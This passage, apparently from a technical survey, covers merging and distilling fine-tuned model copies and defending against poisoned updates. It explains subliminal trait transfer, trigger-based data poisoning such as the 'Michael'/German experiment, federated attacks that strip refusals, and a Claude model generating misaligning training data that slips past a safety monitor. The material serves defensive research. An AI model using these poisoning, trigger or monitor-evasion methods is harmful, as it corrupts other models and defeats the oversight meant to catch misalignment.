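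A veto can also reflect a changed objective. The multiplicative pool is the best of the three rules for combining independent evidence, but the worst for preserving an objective that one copy has lost. Suppose the base model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.9. Nineteen of its twenty copies still do, but the sales firm's copy now refuses with probability 0.001. Linear and geometric pools with equal weights refuse about 85% of the time. The multiplicative pool refuses 0.1% of the time, because it treats any departure from the base model as new evidence, and the nineteen unchanged copies add nothing to offset it.

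The training loss also determines the pool, whether or not the developer thinks of it that way. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, is the extra loss from predicting with Q when the words come from P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · log[P(v)/Q(v)]

where the sum runs over all words v. Let Q be the student's distribution. Ordinary training on text from all the teachers minimises the *forward* divergence, w₁KL(P₁‖Q) + … + wₙKL(Pₙ‖Q), and the best Q is the linear pool. Swapping the two distributions gives the *reverse* divergence:

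w₁KL(Q‖P₁) + … + wₙKL(Q‖Pₙ) = KL(Q‖G) + log c

Here G is the geometric pool and c is its rescaling constant. Only KL(Q‖G) depends on the student, and it is zero when Q equals G. If several teachers judge the same text, switching from forward to reverse KL to make training more stable therefore also changes which pool the student is trained to match.

Training on complete answers improves the linear pool slightly. An answer that begins "Because milk blocks absorption" probably came from the hospital's copy, so the student learns to give more weight to that copy's predictions for the rest of the answer. Raiffa proposed this reweighting for linear pools, and here the developer doesn't need to record any earlier probabilities.

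### Distilling an ensemble

In the federated version, the server sends the same prompts to every copy, combines the probabilities of their answers and trains a student model to match the result. The organisations' documents can stay where they are, but the prompts must resemble the work the copies learned from. Otherwise the copies' answers won't draw on their new knowledge, and the student won't be trained on it.

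*Robust One Round Federated Learning with Predictive Space Bayesian Inference* (Hasan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested the pooling step on small networks. Five participants each trained several sets of weights on their own data and shared them once. The server then combined their predictions with the multiplicative pool. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object, accuracy was 42.1% with pooled predictions, 27.4% with a single average of the participants' weights and 42.5% with many rounds of federated averaging. Pooling's lead over a single average was smaller on CIFAR-10, where the three methods reached 76.8%, 73.6% and 80.7%, respectively.

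A participant that has learned nothing about an image leaves the base probabilities unchanged, so it has no effect on the multiplicative pool, whereas in an average of weights it would dilute what the others had learned. But Hasan and colleagues' method produces an ensemble, so every network must run for every prediction. Distilling the ensemble into one student would leave only one network to run, probably with some loss of accuracy.

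### Specialists that grade the student's attempts

Several developers of language models now train specialists separately and combine them by distillation. They mostly use *routing*, which sends each prompt only to the specialist for its domain, so they don't have to pool the specialists' outputs at each word.

The specialists could simply write answers for the student to learn from. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes combining twelve specialists, calls this the naive route. The student would only learn how to continue text that a specialist had written. When its own writing went wrong, it would have had no training on how to recover. *On-policy distillation* avoids this by training the student on its own attempts:

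1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The developer passes the answer to the specialist for that domain.
3. The specialist computes the probability that it would have given to each word.
4. Training makes a word more likely if the specialist gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the specialist gave it a lower one.

The feedback on a word v is log P_T(v) − log P_S(v), where T is the teacher and S the student. If the student starts as the base model and writes "milk", the hospital copy's feedback is log(0.001/0.3), or −5.7, while for "water" it is +0.47. The average of this feedback over the words the student writes is the negative of the reverse KL. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on a model with seven specialists, describes scoring only the words the student sampled. The developers of Solar Open 2 compare the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary,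 which gives the student more information per answer.

Developers give several reasons for not training one model directly on every domain. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) reports that joint reinforcement learning has to reconcile updates that may compete, while training on one domain after another can make the result depend on the order. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, reports that joint reinforcement learning made it hard to achieve good performance across domains.

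Weight merging can help distillation get started. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) merges five specialists in vision and language, all descended from one base model, into a student that the same five specialists then teach. This makes sense if merging recovers part of each skill, because a student learns best from a teacher it already resembles. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) measures this resemblance by counting how many of the most likely next words the teacher and student share, and reports that the student has more difficulty using the teaching when the overlap is low. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) likewise attributes the method's success to the student already having basic skills in all four of its teachers' domains.

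Routing doesn't guarantee a fair balance between specialists. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) tested the method on Qwen3.5 models of three sizes and found that the student did no better than one taught by the best single specialist. Feedback on following instructions varied several times as much as feedback on mathematics, so it dominated the updates. Rescaling each domain's feedback by its spread helped, mainly by reducing the instruction-following teacher's influence. The teachers' influence had differed from what the developer intended, as the copies' influence can in federated averaging when they take unequal numbers of steps.

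KMed also changes the teacher's score, comparing the specialist with its own base model instead of with the student. The score becomes log(Pᵢ/p), the logarithm of the factor that copy *i* contributes to a multiplicative pool. This separates what the specialist learned from what it already shared with the others, but the difference also includes any habit the specialist picked up.

Routing can also determine which teacher handles prompts that bear on the objective. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two teachers, one for reasoning and tool use and another for helpfulness, safety and conversation. The developer with twenty copies could similarly have the unchanged base model grade responses to every prompt that tests a refusal. This would protect the model's behavior on those prompts, but an ordinary bank query that raises a safety question would still go to the bank's copy.

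### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from data with no apparent connection to them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Instruct a model to love an animal, and have this teacher continue lists of three-digit numbers.
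2. Discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a student from the same base model on the remaining lists, without the instruction.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but less consistently in open models. Students also became misaligned after training on numbers, code or reasoning from a misaligned teacher. In a replication by Nief and colleagues, training a Qwen student on 10,000 lists from a teacher that favored wolves raised the share of the student's answers that named a wolf from 8.9% to 50.4%.

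The explanation that Cloud and colleagues offer depends on the shared starting weights. Suppose the teacher differs from the base model by a small update Δ, and let J be the matrix of rates at which the model's outputs on the number lists change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about JΔ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between that change and the teacher's update is proportional to

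Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the text is about, unless the teacher's update has no effect on the teacher's outputs for that text. If Δ was a gradient step that strengthened the teacher's preference for wolves, the student's step strengthens the student's preference for them too. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that this argument assumes a single step from the shared weights, whereas real training takes many.

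In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the instruction to love an animal acts on the teacher much like a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activations. Training on the teacher's number lists gives the student a similar vector. Undoing the student's change in that vector's direction removed more than half of its preference for the animal. Preferences for four animals did not pass to students, as expected from this explanation, because the vectors for those animals could not make the base model favour them either.

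The effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it rose and then fell as they increased the rank of the student's low-rank adapter, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The wolf student's score fell from 50.4% to 12.9% when it was tested without the system prompt from its training. Blank and colleagues concluded that the effect also needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) produced the effect in a small model by training all the weights with plain gradient steps. Developers shouldn't rely on any of these settings to prevent the effect.

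A shared base model matters more, although transfer can occur without one. When teacher and student came from the same small model, Tang and colleagues found that 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the target animal than any control student, with a median rise of 35 percentage points among those students. When the two models differed in both starting weights and order of training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes another form of transfer that was just as strong between separately trained models with the same tokenizer. The twenty copies share both a base model and a tokenizer, so they are close to the most favourable case for transfer.

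Having many teachers may help. In *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, a study of small digit-recognition networks, Chauhan and Shah (2026) found that the hidden signals from several teachers cancelled out. But this would not protect against a habit that all twenty copies had learned, because their signals would point the same way.

### Why filtering the text is not enough

The same thing happens with ordinary, useful text. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid it. They had both versions answer the same science and general-knowledge questions, kept only the correct answers, and trained smaller student models on them. The students had different base models from their teachers. In tests that set an operational goal against a risk to people, a Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm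 58.7% of the time if it had learned from the cautious teacher and 31.0% if it had learned from the other one. Standard tests of refusal showed no consistent difference, so a developer who ran only those could have missed the change.

The two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2% of positions. Leaving those positions out of training removed between a quarter and two thirds of the difference between their students, depending on the student model. Having another model rewrite the answers did not eliminate the difference for any combination of rewriter and student. Further training on human preferences made the students more cautious, but students of the harm-accepting teacher remained less cautious than students of the original model.

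On-policy distillation doesn't prevent a student from picking up its teacher's misalignment, even though the student trains on its own answers, scored by the teacher, and never sees the teacher's. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B students misaligned teachers built from the same model. The base model gave harmful but coherent answers 6.7% of the time and the teachers 83.3%. Training on the teachers' filtered answers to harmless prompts raised the students' rate to 57.6%, and on-policy scoring raised it to 67.2%. With mathematics problems as the prompts, the rates were 25.6% and 24.5% respectively. Removing the student's own misaligned attempts before each update made no difference in the end.

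In Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail*, researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The student picked up the teacher's habit of doubting that the year was 2026. Dropping the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date had almost no effect, but replacing the teacher's answers to those prompts with another model's removed the habit. Dropping role-play prompts or replacing their answers had the same effects on a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test.

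The researchers count this as evidence against subliminal learning, since the two Gemini models have different starting weights. Tang and colleagues found transfer between unrelated models, which weakens that argument, although milder examples of the habit elsewhere in the data could also explain the result. Either way, filtering the text does not guarantee that only knowledge passes from the copies to the student. If the sales firm's copy gives bad answers about refunds, the developer should have a trusted model write new answers to those prompts rather than delete them, because without them the student would generalize from the copy's other answers.

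The same influence can also help the developer. Askin and colleagues found that an aligned teacher brought misaligned students back close to the base model's behaviour under all three training methods they tried, including on-policy scoring, even though the prompts weren't specifically about safety. The students' behaviour depended mostly on which teacher they learned from, while the data determined how much of that teacher's behaviour they picked up.

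### Cost, reversal and inspection

| | Merging weights | Training on the copies' text | Having the copies grade the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Simple arithmetic on each weight | The copies write answers, then the student trains | The student writes, a copy scores and the student trains, many times over |
| Starting model | All copies need the same one | Copies can have different ones | Copies can differ, but a shared vocabulary makes scoring much easier |
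| What people can read | Nothing directly | All the training text | The student's attempts and the scores |
| Removing one copy's influence | Repeat the merge without it | Delete its text and retrain | Retrain without it |

Distillation needs extra computing resources only during training, because the finished model takes the same resources to run in every case. With routing, one teacher scores each answer, so adding teachers doesn't increase the scoring work. Fitting the teachers in memory is harder. The twelve teachers of Solar Open 2 have 250 billion weights each and don't fit on the accelerators together, so the developers keep them in ordinary memory and load whichever one they need.

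Merging is easier to reverse than distillation. If the developer has kept every update, it can remove the hospital's copy from a plain average by recomputing the average without it, which takes one more pass over the weights. In a distilled student, later training builds on what the student learned from the hospital's copy, so the developer can't subtract that copy's contribution and has to return to a checkpoint from before the student began training on its outputs.

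Reading the copies' text will catch false claims, confidential details and openly bad advice, but not a preference that a copy expresses through its choice between two harmless words. The developer therefore has to test each copy's behaviour before training the model on its outputs, even if every answer looks correct.

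## Limiting the effect of poisoned updates

Most of the bad habits described so far arose by accident during local training, but a participant may also send a poisoned update on purpose. A plain average doesn't limit how far that update can move the result. Suppose nineteen honest copies each raise a weight by 1 and the twentieth sends an update of *x*. The average is (19 + *x*)/20, so an update of 21 doubles the honest result from 1 to 2, an update of −39 turns it into −1, and the attacker can get any other average by choosing *x*.

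*Robust aggregation* means combining updates with a rule that limits how far a minority of bad updates can move the result. Such rules work well when honest copies send similar updates, but copies that work in different places often send different ones. A rule that suppresses unusual updates will also suppress what only one copy has learned.

### Five robust rules

Suppose five copies send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0 for one weight, and the developer suspects that one copy is malicious. The update of 3.0 raises the mean to 1.4, although the other four are close to 1.

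- *Norm clipping* shortens every update that is longer than a limit τ, then averages. It multiplies update Δᵢ by min(1, τ/‖Δᵢ‖), where ‖Δᵢ‖ is the update's length. With τ = 1.2, the 3.0 becomes 1.2 and the average is 1.04. By changing its message, one copy among *n* can move the result by at most 2τ/n, which is 0.48 here.
- The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value for each weight separately, which is 1.0.
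- The *trimmed mean* drops the *f* highest and *f* lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. Dropping one at each end leaves 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, with a mean of 1.03.
- The *geometric median* is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. For a single weight it is the ordinary median, 1.0.
- *Krum* selects one whole update. It scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where *f* is the number of malicious copies the developer allows for, and the lowest score wins. With *f* = 1, the scores are 0.02 for 0.9 and 1.1, 0.01 for each 1.0 and 7.61 for 3.0, so Krum returns 1.0.

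*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) lists how much computation most of these rules require. In the table, *d* is the number of weights.

| Rule | Result | Result if the last update is 103 | What the developer must choose | Work for the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.4 | 21.4 | Nothing | dn |
| Norm clipping | 1.04 | 1.04 | The length limit | dn |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | Nothing | dn |
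| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 1.03 | How many values to trim | dn log n |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | 1.0 | How precisely to approximate it | Several passes of dn |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 | The number of malicious copies | dn² |

With twenty copies, even Krum takes little computation compared with training, so these methods are limited mainly by their assumptions. No rule can guarantee a good result if half or more of the copies are malicious, and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end fails if there are two attackers. Norm clipping needs a limit matched to the typical length of honest updates, which changes during training.

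The rules differ more when there are many weights. Suppose three copies each learn something different, with updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which erases everything they learned. Krum keeps one copy's update and discards the other two. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean.

Poisoned updates can also have a larger effect over a whole run than the limit on any one round allows. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes attacks that add a small, consistent bias at every step, which is hard to detect in any one round but accumulates. It recommends that each copy send a running average of its recent gradients, because this reduces the random noise that can hide such a bias.

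### When the unusual update is an honest discovery

Now suppose the 3.0 came from the hospital's copy, which has learned about a rare drug interaction that no other copy has seen in its data. The correct average is then 1.4, and every robust rule in the table gives a different result. The median removes the hospital's extra contribution completely.

The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so a rule that uses only those numbers must return the same answer. The honest average is 1.0 if the 3.0 is an attack and 1.4 if it is a discovery, so any answer is off by at least 0.2 in one of the two cases. Returning 1.2 gives the smallest worst-case error, but it is off by 0.2 in both cases.

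The same argument gives a general bound. Let *f* of the *n* updates equal D and the rest equal zero. The honest average is zero if the *f* updates are malicious and fD/n if they are honest, so any rule is wrong by at least fD/(2n) in one case. Write δ for the share f/n, and let G measure heterogeneity, as the root-mean-square distance of the honest updates from their average. When all the updates are honest, G² = δ(1 − δ)D², and the unavoidable error is

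(G/2)·√(δ/(1 − δ))

In the five-update example, G is 0.80 and δ is 0.2, which again gives an error of 0.2. The error is proportional to the heterogeneity G. With twenty copies, it is at least 0.17G if two might be malicious, 0.25G if four might be, and 0.41G if eight might be. If the honest copies all send the same update, G is zero and the error can be zero too.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi prove a corresponding result for whole training runs. Whatever algorithm the server uses, there are sets of honest losses for which the squared gradient of the average honest loss never falls below a constant times δG², where G now measures how much the honest copies' gradients differ. Longer training doesn't help, because the server still can't tell which copies are honest.

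Allouah and colleagues show how close particular rules come to this limit. They define a rule's robustness coefficient κ by requiring that its squared error, as an estimate of the honest average, never exceed κ times the variance of the honest updates. Gradient descent with that rule then reaches a point where

‖∇L(θ)‖² ≤ 4κG² + C/T

where L is the average honest loss, T is the number of steps and C is a constant that depends on the loss and the starting weights. The second term vanishes with more training and the first does not. The smallest possible κ is f/(n − 2f). For two attackers among twenty copies that is 0.125, and the trimmed mean has 0.14, while Krum has 1.13 and both medians have 1.27. These figures leave out constant factors, so they show only that the trimmed mean's guarantee improves as attackers become rarer and the others' barely do.

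Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can avoid this bound and reach the true optimum if one model can fit everybody's data and there are few enough attackers. The honest copies' gradients then all shrink towards zero near the joint optimum, so an attacker's updates become easier to recognise as training goes on. A large model may well be able to learn both the hospital's drug interaction and the bank's fraud pattern, so fitting everybody's data is plausible for facts, but it is much less plausible for objectives. If the sales firm rewards an answer that the hospital penalises, no single set of weights satisfies both, and their gradients will still disagree at the end of training.

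The developer can also look beyond the updates by testing the hospital's copy on letters with known answers, or by asking the hospital for the documents behind the change. Karimireddy and colleagues note that earlier methods overcame differences between participants' data when the server held the whole training set. An unusual update is therefore a good reason to investigate a copy before deciding whether to delete what it learned.

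### What robust rules cost minority copies

Robust rules can reduce accuracy even when nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits on data from 20 honest participants, with some digits much rarer than others. When every participant had a similar mixture of digits, all the rules reached between 97.7% and 98.8% accuracy. When each participant had only certain digits, accuracy with the coordinate-wise median fell to 80.4%. The pooled model had learned only the two or three most common digits.

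A simpler example shows the cause. Suppose half the copies send +1, the other half send −1, and one more copy sends either value. The mean is close to zero, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1 or −1, because they are designed to return a typical update and this set has none.

Karimireddy and colleagues propose a remedy called *bucketing*. The server randomly divides the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the group averages. In groups of two, many pairs contain one +1 and one −1, so many of the averages are zero. However, one bad update contaminates its whole group's average. Two attackers among twenty copies (10%) can therefore contaminate two of the ten pairs (20%).

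The table shows accuracy with and without buckets of two when the digits are unevenly divided among participants. The attack columns come from a separate test with balanced classes and five attackers among 25 participants. The attackers only repeated one honest participant's updates, so a filter had no abnormal messages to reject.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, buckets | Attack | Attack, buckets |
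|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Against this attack, the plain mean did better than every robust rule, but that doesn't justify leaving it unprotected, because other attacks can ruin it. Of the robust rules, *centred clipping* consistently came closest to the mean's performance. It limits each update's distance from a guess at the average, rather than the update's length. In the five-update example, a guess of 1.0 and a limit of 0.2 reduce the 3.0 to 1.2, giving a result of 1.04. Unlike the median, centred clipping lets an unusual copy keep some influence, but someone has to choose the limit, and a suitable value depends on how much honest copies differ.

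Allouah and colleagues propose *nearest-neighbour mixing*, which replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, counting itself, before applying a robust rule. They trained on unevenly divided digits with four attackers among 17 participants and tried five attacks. The trimmed mean's worst-case accuracy across these attacks was 27.5% alone, 42.8% with bucketing and 79.0% with mixing. Krum and both medians also had their highest worst-case accuracy with mixing, between 70% and 75%. Plain averaging without attackers reached 98.0%, 19 points above the best defence's worst case.

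Mixing provably improves κ to at most 8f/(n − f) · (κ + 1). With two attackers among twenty copies (f = 2, n = 20), this bound is 0.89(κ + 1), which is hardly an improvement for most rules. The evidence for mixing at that scale is therefore mainly experimental.

Neither method preserves a discovery made by a single copy. In the five-update example, mixing changes each of the first four updates to 1.0 and the fifth from 3.0 to 1.53, but the median is still 1.0. With buckets of two, the median stays between 1.0 and 1.1 however the updates are paired. Client drift worsens the problem by making more honest copies look like outliers.

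Robust aggregation rules such as the median preserve what most copies have learned, whether good or bad. If eleven of the twenty organisations reward their copies for closing a sale at any cost, the median follows those eleven and suppresses the updates from the honest minority.

### Bad data inside an honest copy

A copy can also send a poisoned update without any malice by its owner. The hospital may have collected documents that someone else wrote to mislead a model. Statisticians describe this with *Huber contamination*, in which the data come from

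(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the intended source, Q is an unknown one and the share ε is below one half. Mildner and colleagues therefore make each copy's own loss robust, instead of relying on the server's pooling rule. The usual loss, −log p, has no upper limit, so one example to which the model gives almost no probability can have an enormous effect. They also consider a loss of (1 − p^a)/a, with *a* between zero and one, which never exceeds 1/a. With *a* = 0.5, an example with a probability of one in a million has a loss of 2.0 instead of 13.8.

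The bounded loss protects an honest participant from some bad data, but a dishonest participant can ignore the prescribed loss. The bounded loss also recreates the hospital's problem on a smaller scale. The base model gives very low probability to a true report of a rare drug interaction, so the loss reduces that report's influence just as it reduces a false report's.

### Attacks that look like ordinary helpfulness

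The experiments with digits measured overall accuracy, but an attacker may want the pooled model to perform normally on almost everything and fail in one respect. Karimireddy and colleagues call defending against such attacks a challenging open problem. An attacker of a language model might target its training to refuse harmful requests.

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, studied an attack on federated training that uses instructions and answers. Each attacker controls one participant and can train that participant's copy of the model on any data, but can't change the server or the other copies. The attackers want the shared model to comply with harmful requests and otherwise behave normally. The paper describes the attack as needing only a few malicious participants. The attack reduced the model's safety rate by as much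 as 70%, and none of the six existing federated defences tested recovered more than four percentage points.

Their explanation is that a copy trained to comply with harmful requests learns to answer directly and in detail, which honest copies also learn from ordinary requests. The attackers' updates therefore resemble the honest ones, and a rule for detecting outliers misses them. This is the reverse of the hospital's case, since here the harmful update looks typical.

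Ye and colleagues' defence repairs the pooled model rather than changing the updates. After averaging, the server briefly fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and, to keep it useful, on ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. The server can take these examples from an existing dataset or generate them with a language model, including the pooled model itself. The defence raised safety by up to 69 points, in some cases above the level of a model trained without attackers.

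The developer with twenty copies could do the same without having to identify the attacker. But the repair teaches the model to refuse the kinds of request in the new data, and gives less assurance against a backdoor because the developer doesn't know what trigger to include.

### How much poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs* (2025) found no share of pretraining data below which poisoning is harmless. About 250 poisoned documents compromised models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights to a similar degree, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The paper found the same pattern in fine-tuning. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found the larger ones significantly more susceptible.

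Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, an attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples as with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples and found broad misalignment only when the share of bad examples passed a threshold somewhere between 25% and 75%. These studies planted different behaviours in different ways, so they don't directly contradict one another, but a developer can't take a safe threshold from any of them.

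*Persona Features* also found that an internal feature associated with misalignment became active when only 5% of the data was bad, while behavioural tests still found no misalignment. Measuring such features in each copy may therefore warn a developer earlier than testing the copy's answers. However, this works only for features researchers already know about, and a backdoor may not activate the feature until the trigger appears.

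Clean data can make poisoned data more effective. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 5,000 lists of numbers. A teacher model instructed to answer in German had written the lists in response to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the student model never answered in German after training on them. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the unmodified model had written for users with other names or no name, the student answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

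Longer training doesn't explain the result. When trained on the same 5,000 lists for as many steps as the largest mixture, the student still never answered in German. When trained on twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, it answered in German at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues offer a simple statistical explanation. In the poisoned examples, the task and the name always occur together, so nothing in the data shows which of them goes with German. Training that keeps the student close to the base model tends to link German to the task, and ordinary conversation doesn't involve lists of numbers, so the link never shows. Clean examples of the same task rule out that link and leave the name as the explanation. In their model, the share of the trait that appears when the name is present is

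L = 1/[1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones, from zero to one. The constants *a* and *c* represent the resistance to linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated examples leaves it at 0.03. The formula doesn't cover every result, since a second small model learned the trait from poisoned lists alone once there were about 50,000 of them.

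The effect also occurs with data other than number lists and with harmful traits. In another experiment, the poisoned examples were answers that exploited the way a task was graded, given under a special prompt that asked for this. The clean examples were ordinary answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt. A student trained only on the poisoned examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the special prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When only 20% of the examples were poisoned, the rate was 15.7% under the special prompt and stayed at 4.5% under the normal one.

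If a developer trains one model on text from twenty copies, one of them poisoned, the nineteen honest copies could supply clean examples that contrast with the poisoned ones. Clarke and colleagues warn of this in distillation from several specialised models, where one specialist's domain could act as the trigger. The student might then mislead customers only in sales conversations, and a general safety test would miss it. The same could happen when copies pool gradients after every step, since the shared model then learns from the combined data. The effect of a single merge is less clear, because no copy trains on the mixture.

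These experiments show that a developer can't assume the combination is safe after clearing each organisation's data separately. They used small models, mostly with low-rank adapters, and data made for the purpose, so they don't show how common the problem is in practice. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal a text's source, such as templates and tags, but haven't tested this as a defence. In the German experiment, removing the names from all the examples eliminated the effect. But some revealing features can't be removed, since the sales firm's text would still be about sales without its template.

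### Harmful data that passes screening

Screening each organisation's text before training is still worthwhile, but a determined writer can get past it. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, told a Claude model to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by writing fiction and role-play.

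The test was deliberately one-sided, since an outside organisation wouldn't normally have the monitor to practise against, and Anthropic uses screening as one of several defences. But a participant who submits data every week and learns which examples were rejected gets some of the information that practising against the monitor would provide, so the developer should be careful about how much it reveals. Balcells Obeso and colleagues suggest testing and improving future monitors with the data that Claude found.

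Screening a student's own attempts doesn't keep out a teacher's misalignment either, as the distillation experiments by Askin and colleagues showed. Testing each copy's behaviour before merging can also miss problems. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that models that pass safety tests individually can be made to fail them once merged. The developer must therefore rerun the safety tests on every merged model, including any trial merge it might release.

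### Inspecting updates and keeping them private

All the robust rules except clipping need to compare individual updates, which the organisations may not want the developer to see. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) describes privacy as a promise of federated learning. An update can reveal some of the data used to compute it, so protecting privacy may require hiding the updates too.

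*Secure aggregation* lets a server learn the sum of the updates without learning any individual update. Each pair of copies agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose the bank's update is 1.0, the hospital's is 3.0 and their secret number is 57. The bank sends 58 and the hospital sends −54. Neither message reveals anything useful by itself, but they add up to 4.0. A real system uses a different random number for every weight and needs a way to recover if a copy drops out.

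With the five updates from before, the server could recover only their sum, 7.0. It could calculate the mean, 1.4, but it couldn't find the median, trim the extremes, run Krum or detect that a copy had sent 3.0. Hiding the individual updates would give the hospital the protection it wants for its patients, but it would protect an attacker equally well. It would also prevent the developer from later subtracting one copy's update, unless somebody else had kept it.

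Cryptographers have proposed ways to keep part of both protections. A copy can prove that its update is no longer than a fixed limit without revealing the update. This enforces norm clipping and limits how far one participant can move the average, but it doesn't stop poisoned updates of ordinary length, such as those in Ye and colleagues' experiments.

Another compromise is to use secure aggregation within small groups and a robust rule between them. With five groups of four copies, the server receives five averages and can take their median. This is bucketing with larger buckets, so it has the same weakness. Two attackers among twenty copies could contaminate two of the five groups. Larger groups hide each organisation better but leave the server with fewer averages to compare. They also dilute the hospital's discovery, which the median may then remove.

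The copies can instead run the whole robust rule under encryption, or inside a sealed processor that reveals only the result. This preserves the rule exactly. But comparing billions of encrypted numbers takes much more computation than adding them, and everyone must trust the sealed processor's manufacturer.

Ye and colleagues propose repairing and testing the pooled model, which needs no access to individual updates and so works even if they all stay secret. But if a test fails, the developer won't know which copy caused the failure. With twenty organisations under contract, the developer could ask each to deposit its unmasked update with an independent auditor, who would open the updates only after a failed test. The auditor could also ask the hospital what its copy had learned before anyone discarded its update.

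## How merging can weaken safety training without an attacker

The merged model could refuse fewer harmful requests than the base model even if an auditor found no sign of an attack in any of the twenty updates. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and merging can preserve, remove or worsen that damage. The result depends mainly on how many copies share the damage and how strongly the developer adds their updates.

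### Why ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals

A copy that writes hospital letters for a month receives thousands of requests it should fulfil and almost none it should refuse. Training on these requests makes the copy more likely to answer directly, with almost no examples of refusal to counter the effect. Refusals depend on weights that other behaviour also uses, so the training can change how the copy responds to requests unrelated to hospital letters.

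Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tuned a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on four harmless tasks. The original model complied with 1.2% of 330 harmful instructions. Compliance rose to 3.5% after training on the use of software tools, 11.7% after coding, 14.8% after reasoning problems and 38.9% after conversations between patients and doctors. The medical data may have done the most damage because it trains a model to answer personal questions in ordinary prose, which is also the form of many harmful requests. The same medical training did less damage to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, raising compliance from 5.9% to 9.8%.

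A copy can lose some of its refusals without acquiring a new objective. It may help a user who asks for something dangerous and still treat everyone else well.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also cause *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material. The model therefore seems to have learned from the apparent intent behind the code as well as from the code itself.

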